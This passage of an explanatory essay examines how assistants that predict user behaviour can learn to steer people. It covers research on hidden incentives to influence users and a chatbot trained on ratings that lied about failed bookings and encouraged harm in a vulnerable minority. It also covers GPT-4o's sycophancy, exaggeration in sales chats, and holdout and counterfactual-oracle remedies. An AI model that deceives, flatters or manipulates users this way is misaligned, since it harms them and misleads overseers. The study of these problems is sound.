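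Short reward periods cause a different problem. Training that counts only the next step can reward clickbait, because the click comes immediately and the user's loss of trust comes later. A longer period would include that loss and make clickbait less rewarding. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of period reliably removes the incentive to influence people.

Fixing which version of Bob's preferences counts doesn't help much either. If the system judges outcomes by his initial preferences, it leaves him alone when he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. But if he starts out as a believer, it gets the most reward by keeping him one, even if he later begins to change his mind. Another rule allows a policy only if every version of Bob would prefer it to doing nothing, which in his case rules out everything except doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives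 and found that each risked either unwanted influence or excessive caution.

### When a short-sighted assistant behaves as if it looked ahead

Rewarding an assistant only for immediate results may not be enough to stop it from learning to make its user more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows why. In the paper's terms, an incentive to influence the data is present if doing so would improve performance, revealed if the learning algorithm would learn to do so given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the model does it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden, and a change to the training method can reveal it.

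In one small test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the right answer for each. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable on the next step, which lowers later errors. In a second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent that maximizes only its current-round score should always defect.

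Models given ordinary training passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The measure of success stayed the same, but with large populations the models often sacrificed present performance for later gains. Models that happened to improve their own future conditions scored better, so they were more likely to be copied.

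Companies do something similar when they run A/B tests. Suppose one version of Ana's assistant adapts and another steers, and the company keeps the one with more matches. If the test lasts 10 days, the adapting version wins, with a match rate of 40% against the steering version's 30%. If it lasts 30 days, the steering version wins with 57%. Each version could have come from training that looked only one step ahead.

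Krueger and colleagues also found a failure without outer selection. They used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the reward for each choice and usually takes the choice with the higher estimate. They set it to ignore future reward, yet in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The agent seldom switched, so its estimates mixed the effect of the present move with the benefit left over from the previous one. An assistant could make the same mistake if it has suggested notes for weeks. Today's suggestion may do well partly because Ana has grown used to them, but a single-step reward would credit all of the success to today's suggestion.

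Their last experiment simulated a news recommender. By design, users became more interested in whatever kind of article the system put at the top, and people who liked the top articles used the service more. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training made the recommender more accurate and made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The faster change appeared only when accuracy was above 60%. Below that, population-based training changed users less than ordinary training did. The researchers interpret this to mean that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive, but the 60% figure is specific to their simulation and can't serve as a safety threshold for real assistants.

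### An experiment with vulnerable users

Language models can learn harmful forms of influence from feedback, at least when the users are simulated. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on its best- and worst-rated conversations, then used the new version for the next round of conversations.

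The experiments used four settings: a therapy chatbot, a booking assistant, advice on risky choices, and political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking assistant, for example, learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the errors and disliked hearing about them. The therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft if the user wanted approval for them.

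At first all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made most of the therapy users reward sound advice and left a small minority who could be won over by harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while behaving well with almost everyone else. The descriptions of these vulnerable users often made them sound gullible or dependent, but the effect persisted when they didn't.

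The researchers tried two remedies:

- **Adding safety training data.** This did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests, which could make a harmful model look safer.
- **Filtering out harmful conversations before training.** Another model, GPT-4o-mini, decided which to remove. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting it replaced one kind of deception with another. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

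Tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no difference between the harmful models and the original, and showed none when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

This is strong evidence that training can teach a chatbot to find a small group of people who respond to influence, but it bears more on single-step reward than on lasting habits. The conversations ran for only one or two exchanges, and each began with a newly generated situation, so the chatbot could not change someone over weeks and benefit later. It also learned to win approval rather than to make people predictable. Rewarding an assistant when its predictions match what users do would encourage it to look for people who follow suggestions, whether or not they like the result.

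Williams and colleagues did not run the experiment with real users, which they considered too costly and ethically difficult. They point to work by Wen and others in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. That work supports the general mechanism, but not the specific finding about a vulnerable 2% of users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

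A milder version of the problem affected ChatGPT users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

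OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see the problem and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

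In this case, users rewarded a model for agreeing with them, and their approval then helped persuade the company to release it. But the evidence for the role of ratings is weaker than a controlled experiment would provide. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift toward flattery, and doesn't report the effect of removing that reward alone. It had also seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so broadly. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model planned to change its users or that they became easier to predict.

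In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback, and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues' reasoning suggests that this should discourage flattery that people come to resent, just as a longer time horizon discourages clickbait. It could also reward slower kinds of influence, such as encouraging people to depend on the product, if they report being satisfied afterwards.

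### Would an assistant learn to do this in practice?

The steering example shows that an incentive can exist, but an assistant may never learn to act on it. There is good reason to expect that many current assistants won't.

Most of them use short reward periods, from seconds for Cursor Tab to a few hours for Composer, while steering Ana doesn't increase total reward until the second week. Ordinary discounting further reduces the incentive to steer. With a discount factor of 0.95 per suggestion and 40 suggestions a day, a reward one day later counts for 13% of its value, far below the 87% that steering requires. Spotify's podcast recommender is an exception, because it values a recommendation by the listening that follows over 60 days. That is long enough to reward a recommendation for creating a habit, which may be what the company wants.

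Experiments with longer periods have given the sceptics some support. Williams and colleagues trained over as many as 10 steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They blame unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve, so the result is better evidence about their method than about whether the incentive exists.

The assistant also has to try the strategy before training can reinforce it. An assistant that suggests notes at random on 40% of days has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so ten days in a row, so Ana's assistant would probably never try it by accident. Among a million users, however, about 100 would receive such a run, and training could draw on the results. Training might also produce the strategy gradually, if five or six days of nudging created part of the habit.

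Noise protects an individual from steering more than it protects a large population, because a small gain is harder to detect in one person's data. Suppose the assistant has one chance to match each day, and steering adds only one match a month. Chance alone shifts the monthly total by about 2.7 matches. Measuring the gain to within half a match (one standard error) would take about 58 months with Ana using steering and another 58 without it. Her habits would have changed for other reasons over those nearly ten years. A company with 58 users in each group could make the same comparison in one month.

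The effects on people may also be small, as in the trial of phone notifications, and nudges that don't work would earn an assistant little reward. But a few people may respond strongly, and the therapy chatbot learned to treat 2% of its users differently. Whether an assistant could do the same with habits depends on how well it can recognise the people who respond, and its user model would give it much of the information it needs.

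## Does later behaviour show what helped the person?

Suppose Ana's assistant keeps every prediction hidden, so its predictions can't influence what she does. It learns to correctly predict that after long meetings she will usually watch videos for half an hour before starting her notes. If the assistant then started acting on those predictions, it would open the video site for her.

Shaikh and colleagues raise this objection to LongNAP themselves, with their example of the habitual procrastinator. They compare the problem to filter bubbles, in which a social media feed keeps showing people what they already click on, and to chatbots that flatter their users. They suggest asking people about their values as a remedy, but they haven't yet tried this with LongNAP.

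Making the model more accurate wouldn't resolve the objection. An assistant designed to help Ana avoid the videos would need the same forecast to predict when she was about to start watching. The mistake is to treat the probability that she will do something as a measure of how much she would benefit from help with it.

### The case for waiting

Developers could instead ask people what they think of the assistant's help, but people who answer straight away have to guess how things will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this with chatbots that advise people on a choice, such as which television to buy. A customer who rates the conversation as it ends hasn't used the television yet, so a chatbot can earn a better rating by exaggerating how good the television is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common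 way to train chatbots on people's judgements, then reinforces the exaggeration.

Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), puts the outcome before the rating.

1. The user talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy.
2. A world model, meaning a model that predicts consequences, simulates what happens next, such as whether the television has the resolution the user needed.
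3. An evaluator sees this outcome and only then judges the conversation.
4. Training uses that judgement as the reward.

The chatbot no longer gains by exaggerating, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what it claimed. The world model may make errors, but the chatbot can't skew them in its own favour if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input.

Liang and colleagues also work out how much an evaluator can miss by seeing only the first *N* steps of the outcome. If the benefit on each day lies between 0 and 1, and each further day counts for γ times as much as the one before, the unseen part is at most

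γ^(*N*+1) / (1 − γ),

out of a possible total of 1 / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, an evaluator who sees everything up to day 30 misses at most 20% of the possible total, and one who sees up to day 60 misses at most 4%.

In their shopping experiments, each user had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or none. Only the chatbot could see the full specifications. The researchers scored the result −1 if the user bought a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 if the user bought nothing. If the product was suitable, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, played the users and simulated the outcomes.

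Training a small chatbot on immediate feedback produced an average rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true score of −0.71. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on feedback given with hindsight lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised the true score to 0.18. The true score was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes.

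The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding and again after learning whether their product met the requirement. Those who had bought something could then return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
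| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots differ only slightly in their immediate ratings but clearly in their returns. A return is later behaviour, much like Ana deleting a document she accepted on Monday. This is good evidence that what people do after an outcome can reveal harm that their first reaction doesn't.

The experiment made the outcome unusually easy to judge, though. The researchers gave each participant the requirement, so a single fact determined whether the purchase succeeded. Ana has no such test for whether opening her document was a good idea. Nobody in the study spent money on a product or used one over time, and participants who didn't buy got no further information, so they couldn't discover that the chatbot had discouraged them from a good purchase. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes with long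 chains of causes would need more elaborate simulations.

### Asking people in advance

A developer could also ask people beforehand when they would like help. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* that the answers can mislead. They asked 50 people who regularly handle work email to imagine being a project manager. Each person saw 15 pairs of email scenarios and chose the one in each pair where they would rather have an AI system draft the reply. The scenarios differed in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the sender's importance, and whether the request was routine or new. Participants then ranked these four factors by importance.

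On average, participants ranked urgency first, but urgency had no measurable overall effect on their choices. Effort had a large effect, and the odds that participants chose an email were about 14 times higher if it was high-effort. Lai and colleagues derived one set of weights from the rankings and another from the choices, then checked how many of the 750 choices each set predicted.

| Source of the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type | Correct predictions |
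|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What participants said | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| What participants chose | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

The rule based on people's own rankings did worse than one that ignored those rankings, but only by nine choices out of 750. Participants ranked effort a close second to urgency (average ranks of 2.18 and 2.06), so Lai and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a complete inversion of preferences. The weights based on choices also had an advantage, because they seem to come from the same choices they were used to predict.

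These choices were also hypothetical, and nobody received a draft. The study therefore compares two kinds of statement about what people want, and can't show which kind leads to more useful help. It suggests that people are poor at explaining their choices in general terms afterwards. Urgency came up in 20% of the explanations they gave while making a choice, but in 66% of those they gave in the survey at the end. Asking someone about the email in front of them may therefore be more informative than a settings page that asks when they want help.

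### When more use goes with less benefit

Even long, careful observation can mislead if people do things they would rather not do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

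Their model splits a user into an impulsive self, which reacts only to the current item, and a forward-looking self, whose preferences count as what the user really wants. Applied to Ana's videos, it has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of a video while she still wants to watch.
- *W* is what the same time would be worth elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each video, that she still wants another.
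- *p* is the chance that a video draws her straight into the next one, whether or not she wants it. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

If she visits the site, her expected number of videos is

1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*),

and her expected net benefit is

(*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*).

The first term in each formula covers the time when she wants to watch. The second term covers the time after that, when she gains nothing and loses *W* with every video. If the net benefit would be negative, her forward-looking self stays away from the site. The table uses *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1.

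| Version of the site | *q* | *p* | Videos per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder still to stop watching | 0.90 | 0.85 | None, as she stays away | 0 |

A log of viewing would show the same rise from 10 to 14 videos whether the site had become harder to leave or more interesting. Making it harder to leave cuts Ana's benefit from 5 to 1, while making it more interesting raises her benefit to 7. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the site can change only *p*, the value that maximises viewing leaves the user with no net benefit. For Ana that value is 5/6, at which she watches 15 videos a visit. If *p* rose any higher, she would give up the site, so a company watching the log would see steady growth and then a sudden collapse.

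Compelling content can be good for people. Suppose the videos also get better as they get harder to stop watching, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*. Ana's benefit then rises from 5 to a peak of 6 at *p* = 0.5, when she watches 11 videos. Her viewing keeps rising, to between 18 and 19 videos, but by then her benefit has fallen to zero. In this example, more viewing is a sign of more benefit only when the increase is small.

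In this model, the forward-looking self decides whether to visit, so whether Ana comes back is better evidence of benefit than how long she stays. LongNAP's reward covers only about two minutes of activity, most of it in the middle of something the person has already started. An assistant that opened the video site for Ana would bypass the decision that is the best evidence of what she wants.

The model is theoretical, with no data to support it, and it rests on the assumption that the forward-looking self is right. Half an hour of videos might be the rest Ana needs before she can write decent notes, but her log would look the same if the videos were only a distraction.

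Behaviour can also be a poor guide when there is no inner conflict. Ana may start with email because her computer opens it at login, or write her notes in a program she dislikes because her employer requires it. She may keep a document because deleting it takes more trouble than leaving it. If the assistant offers only "accept" and "dismiss", dismissing a document could mean that she wants it an hour later or that she doesn't want it at all.

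Platforms that collect a lot of data on later behaviour probably give too much weight to quick reactions. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views mostly reflect fast, emotional responses, so recommenders learn what people react to rather than what they would choose on reflection. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults designed news feeds. Their comments suggest that platforms keep using engagement measures because these suit their business, and that users have few ways to intervene.

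### Combining behaviour with what people say

An assistant can use both kinds of evidence by keeping the prediction and using the person's stated values to decide whether to act on it. Those values can set the benefit *b* of wanted help and the harm *c* of an intrusion in Horvitz's threshold for acting, *c* / (*b* + *c*). If Ana says that help with her notes does three times as much good as an intrusion does harm, the threshold is 25%. If she says that help with finding videos is worth nothing, *b* is zero and the threshold is 100%, so the assistant never acts on that prediction, however accurate it is.

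A developer could instead multiply the training reward by these values, but the model would then predict notes too often and could no longer predict when Ana was about to put them off.

This approach depends on people being able to state their values, and how a developer asks seems to matter. Shaikh and colleagues suggest building on *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which 400 people described a custom feed of posts from the social network Bluesky. Half then described it again in an interview with a language model, which asked about the feed's purpose, its topics and the kinds of post they liked. The others wrote a second description themselves, following instructions that covered similar points.

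Of the people interviewed, 48% preferred the feed from the interview and 29% preferred their original one. For the second written description, the figures were 33% and 28%, too close to show a real preference. The interview also cut the share of posts that people disliked from 28% to 22%. However, some participants found the resulting feed repetitive, and everyone judged the posts within the same session. The study shows that interviews help people describe what they want to see, but it doesn't show that seeing it benefits them.

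*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) comes closer to literal weighting. Users set the importance of a range of basic human values, and the system reorders their feed to match. Two studies found that users could understand the resulting feeds.

In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted people's preferences for proactive assistants into five categories, including when to interrupt and how much to do without asking. They trained an assistant on 1,000 simulated people, then adapted it to each real user through simple feedback. In a study with 34 people, participants more often preferred the personalised assistant's responses, and their reported satisfaction and trust rose as it adapted. The participants responded to scenarios, so the study couldn't measure whether the help improved their working day.

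The developer could also ask the person for a judgement once the outcome is known, as RLHS does in simulation. Ana's assistant could ask on Friday whether opening the document on Monday had been useful. Each question interrupts the person, so the developer could ask about only a few suggestions, and would have to wait for the answers, as with any late outcome.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that might distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

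The ratings were different when the transcript showed that the harm had occurred. Some users had sent personal messages that Claude had drafted, and many regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Approval in such cases was well below average. But where users had come to believe something false, approval stayed above average, presumably because most of them never noticed. The data can't show how the same people would have rated a different reply, and each rating covered a whole conversation. Still, the pattern fits the fact that people can correct a rating in hindsight only if they recognise that something went wrong. Ana might say on Friday that she regretted the videos, but not if the assistant had wrongly convinced her that they help her concentrate.

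The remaining approach is to let people inspect and correct what the assistant has learned. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a version of this with a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. The extension keeps a readable list of what a person wants to see more of or avoid. During browsing, it prompts the person about videos that may or may not fit the list and suggests additions. For example, if someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it may suggest adding video games to the things to avoid. It also adjusts the feed by simulating viewing behaviour and by inserting and removing videos.

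For ten days, eight people used Compass and seven used a version in which they had to start every change themselves.

| Measure | Compass | Changes only on the user's initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements to preferences per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed that people wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on it | 58.7% | 21.0% |

The study had only 15 participants, all recruited from a university, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. The comparison also changed several things at once, and Barua and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in the feed to the automatic adjustments. But the second group made almost no refinements, which matches earlier findings that people rarely use such controls. If Ana's assistant put its user model on a settings page and left her to find it, she would probably never correct it. She would be more likely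 to correct it if the assistant asked her a short question when it was unsure.

Even with prompts, people using Compass mostly set preferences about topics and seldom addressed broader patterns such as compulsive use. Habitual procrastination is also a broader pattern, and Ana would have to notice it and say she wanted it to change. Resetting the assistant is easier because she doesn't need to know what is wrong, but it also discards anything useful the assistant had learned. The effect of a reset also wouldn't last if Ana kept watching videos after meetings. LongNAP learned a good deal about each person's habits from a month of recordings, so a reset assistant trained only on her behaviour would soon be ready to open the site for her again.

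## How can self-confirmation be measured and reduced?

A developer can't tell from a log of assisted meetings how much of Ana's note-writing the assistant caused. The developer also needs some moments when the assistant didn't interfere, or a model of how she responds when it does. The simplest way to get such moments is to toss a coin to decide whether to show each suggestion, and the most demanding method is to simulate how her habits would have developed without the assistant. Most of the evidence about these methods comes from advertising, recommender systems and health messaging. Even there, *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) found that models of how recommenders change people are used mainly to anticipate or control the changes, and much less to monitor them.

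### Hiding some predictions at random

In a holdout, the assistant keeps its predictions hidden for a randomly chosen set of moments or users. For moments, the procedure is short.

1. The assistant makes its prediction and decides whether it would show it.
2. If it would, a random draw hides the prediction anyway, say 10% of the time.
3. The log records the prediction, the result of the draw and what Ana did next.

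The draw has to come after the assistant has decided to show a prediction. Otherwise the hidden group would include low-confidence predictions that the assistant would never have shown, which would make the comparison unfair.

Suppose the assistant would have opened the notes document after 1,000 meetings. It opens the document after 900 of them, and Ana writes notes 50% of the time. It holds back after the other 100, and she writes notes 30% of the time. The estimated effect is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of

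√(0.5 × 0.5 / 900 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 100) = 0.049.

The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 20 points, plus or minus 10. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from the 100 hidden meetings. An even split would reach the same precision after about 390 meetings but would withhold the document almost 200 times.

If Ana has ten meetings a week, 1,000 meetings take about two years. If the effect really is 20 points, hiding the document 100 times for the holdout also leaves her with about 20 fewer sets of notes. A company with many users can get its answer in days, but that answer is an average over those users.

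Health researchers call this design a micro-randomised trial, and the trial of phone notifications for people with high blood pressure is one example. *Personalizing digital mental health* describes another, in which people received text messages for 60 days. Each day they were randomly assigned one of six kinds of message or no message, each with a probability of one in seven, and they rated their mood about three hours after the message. Researchers have also begun to use the design on AI systems. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) applies it to a tool for practising therapy skills and estimates only immediate effects.

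Tests of assistants that predict a user's next action have been weaker. For example, Zerhoudi and Granitzer relied on a before-and-after comparison for their browser extension, when they could easily have hidden a random tenth of its suggestions.

Simulated users are cheaper than real ones, but they can't yet be used to measure the size of the effect. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tested the same four proactive assistants with different language models playing the user. Claude accepted between 23% and 49% of offers, depending on the assistant, while Qwen accepted between 74% and 80%. The assistants ranked in the same order, so such a simulation may help a developer choose between two designs, but it can't show how often a suggestion would change what Ana does.

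### Habits that have already changed

A holdout of moments misses any influence that lasts from one meeting to the next. Suppose that after a year with the assistant, Ana writes notes after 60% of meetings when it opens the document and 40% when it doesn't. The holdout measures a 20-point effect. It doesn't capture the rise in her rate without the document from 30% to 40%, because every held-out meeting comes after a year of suggestions.

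To measure that change, a developer needs people who have never had the suggestions. Engineers at Google faced the same problem with search ads, because people who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to separate a learned habit from the immediate effect of what people see on the screen. The table adapts both methods to people like Ana.

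| Group | Suggestions over the past year | Suggestions today | Writes notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | 30% |
| B | No | Yes | 50% |
| C | Yes | No | 40% |
| D | Yes | Yes | 60% |

One method is to end the experiment with a "post-period", in which everyone gets the same treatment. If the developer switches the suggestions off for everyone, they compare C with A, and the 10-point difference must come from what the two groups experienced earlier. But the developer has to wait for a result until the treatment is over, which at Google usually took about three months.

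The other method gives a result every day. Each morning, the developer draws a fresh group from a large pool of people who normally get no suggestions, and gives them suggestions for that day only. Comparing D with B again isolates the 10 points due to habit, since both groups see suggestions that day. The assistant's total effect, D minus A, is 30 points, but the holdout of moments measures only D minus C, which is 20.

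Long-term studies like these contributed to Google's decision to cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. But Hohnhold and colleagues measured learning only for whole populations. Researchers can use a holdout of users to estimate how much an assistant changes people on average, but not how much it has changed Ana, because nobody can observe her both with and without a year of suggestions.

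The control group also has to suit the question. *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (2025) reports an experiment in which a financial company randomly divided 6.4 million users between its usual tax-season messages and messages managed by AI agents. Both groups received messages, so the experiment can't measure what people would have done without any.

Comparing heavy users with light users cannot replace random assignment. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week study by Fang and colleagues that randomly assigned people to different ways of using a chatbot. The assignment had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already doing badly.

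Measuring the loop doesn't stop it. If the developer keeps training the model on the 900 assisted meetings, its predictions will keep drifting upward, and the holdout will only show by how much. Jiang and colleagues found in their simulation that showing things at random doesn't necessarily stop people's habits from drifting either. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021) extended that simulation in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*. They found that random noise in the user's interests didn't stop the drift, but a chance at each step that the user would lose interest and start afresh did limit it.

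### Scoring only the hidden predictions

The developer can also train the assistant on the hidden meetings alone, giving it no reward or penalty for predictions that Ana saw.

The idea comes from work on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, wanted an oracle with no reason to manipulate the people reading its answers. In their "counterfactual oracle", a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer. The reward is

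*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *o* is the oracle's answer, *F* is the true outcome and *S* is a proper scoring rule. *I* is 1 if the answer stayed hidden and 0 if anyone saw it. An answer that changes the world by being read earns nothing for doing so, and the oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read it. For Ana's assistant, that is her unassisted behaviour.

One experiment tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If the prediction stayed hidden, a company made its normal profit. If the prediction became public, the company made 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, a company with a normal profit of 6 made 7.8 if the public prediction was 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but never on public ones, because it had learned to predict what profits would be without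 its influence.

The main drawback is that the assistant gets little training data. With a 10% holdout and ten meetings a week, Ana's assistant gets one training example a week from this kind of meeting. Hiding more predictions speeds up the training but makes the assistant less useful in the meantime. LongNAP avoided this trade-off by using old recordings, but those don't reflect later changes in a person's work.

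A hidden prediction must also be hidden from everything that might act on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer has been erased, because the first would then be predicting a world influenced by the second. The equivalent mistake would be to suppress the notes document but let the calendar app remind Ana to write up the meeting, or let the assistant offer the document five minutes later.

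Each prediction must be scored separately for this reward to remove the incentive to influence Ana. If the developer adds up the scores on hidden predictions over several months, the assistant can still increase its total by using the suggestions it shows Ana to make her habits more regular, and so easier to predict.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that an answer of this kind assumes nobody reads it, when the person asking will. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed. Her investors will see the reply, so she wants to know her chances once they have seen it. But several replies may each come true when announced, and an oracle's choice between them would then determine her chances. Heitzig therefore proposes a fixed rule that reports a range. In simple cases, the range runs from the probability with no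 answer given to the self-fulfilling value that repeated questioning would reach. For Ana's notes, the range would be 30% to 50%.

The objection is right about forecasts that people ask for and read, but it applies less to a user model. A developer who wants to know what Ana does without help needs the 30%, and can estimate separately how the document changes that figure. The 50% helps with other decisions, such as how many documents to prepare.

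Some proposals try to get the same answer without hiding any predictions. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the erasures happen only inside the model that the system uses for planning. A developer could likewise ask a language model to predict what Ana would do if nobody saw its predictions. But *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor, so a model given that premise might base its prediction on some strange situation that would explain it. Hiding the predictions for real meetings avoids this problem because the developer can observe what people do instead of relying on the model to simulate it.

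### Reweighting the log

A developer may be unable to hide predictions at a fixed rate but have an assistant that already behaves somewhat randomly. If the log records the probability of each option the assistant took, called its propensity, the developer can correct for the assistant's choices afterwards using inverse-propensity weighting.

To estimate Ana's unassisted rate, let *h*ᵢ be 1 if the assistant stayed quiet after meeting *i* and 0 if it didn't, let *y*ᵢ be 1 if she wrote notes, and let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the assistant would stay quiet. Over *n* meetings, the estimate is

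(1 / *n*) × Σ *h*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ.

Each meeting after which the assistant stayed quiet represents similar meetings after which it acted. If it stays quiet after one client meeting in ten, each such meeting counts ten times.

Suppose Ana has 100 client meetings and 100 internal ones. Without the assistant, she would write up 50% of the client meetings and 10% of the internal ones, or 30% overall. The assistant predicts that client meetings will need notes, so it stays quiet after 10% of client meetings and 80% of internal ones.

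| Type of meeting | Quiet meetings | Notes written | Weight | Weighted notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | 10 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Internal | 80 | 8 | 1.25 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 13 | | 60 |

The unweighted rate is 13 / 90, or 14%, which is less than half the true figure. The weighted estimate is 60 / 200, or 30%.

The method's weakness is its variance. If Ana had written up six of the ten quiet client meetings instead of five, the estimate would rise by 5 points. The estimate's standard error is about 11 points, compared with about 3 if the assistant had stayed quiet after all 200 meetings. If the assistant stayed quiet after 1% of client meetings, a single set of notes would count 100 times and move the estimate by 50 points. An assistant with a strict threshold, like LookOut's, never stays quiet above it, so *p*ᵢ is zero and no weighting can recover what would have happened if it had.

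We can use the same weights to correct training by multiplying the error on each example by 1 / *p*ᵢ. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) lists this among the main remedies for data skewed by which items a recommender showed. For a feedback loop that worsens the skew each round, it lists collecting random data or using reinforcement learning.

In practice, the probabilities are often missing. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, explain that calculating them takes a lot of computation when a catalogue is large, and that many systems are designed to draw an item without calculating its probability. Generated text is harder still, because any exact wording has a tiny probability, which makes the weights enormous.

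They propose also logging an alternative that the system could have shown but didn't, and how likely it was relative to the one shown. Suppose Ana's assistant could have opened either a blank document or one with a drafted first paragraph, and the draft was three times as likely. Within that pair, the draft has a probability of 75% and the blank document 25%, however improbable each exact text was. Athey and colleagues call each such choice a micro experiment. One experiment provides little evidence, but thousands together can show whether drafts lead people to write more notes. For a chatbot, the extra logging takes a second request to the model, which a developer can run later on a sample of conversations.

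The result is the effect of drafts as the assistant produces them, so if drafts usually come with clearer titles, some of the effect may be due to the titles. Because the comparison is between two suggestions, it shows what users do without help only if showing nothing is one of the outputs the system can sample, as it is for Cursor Tab.

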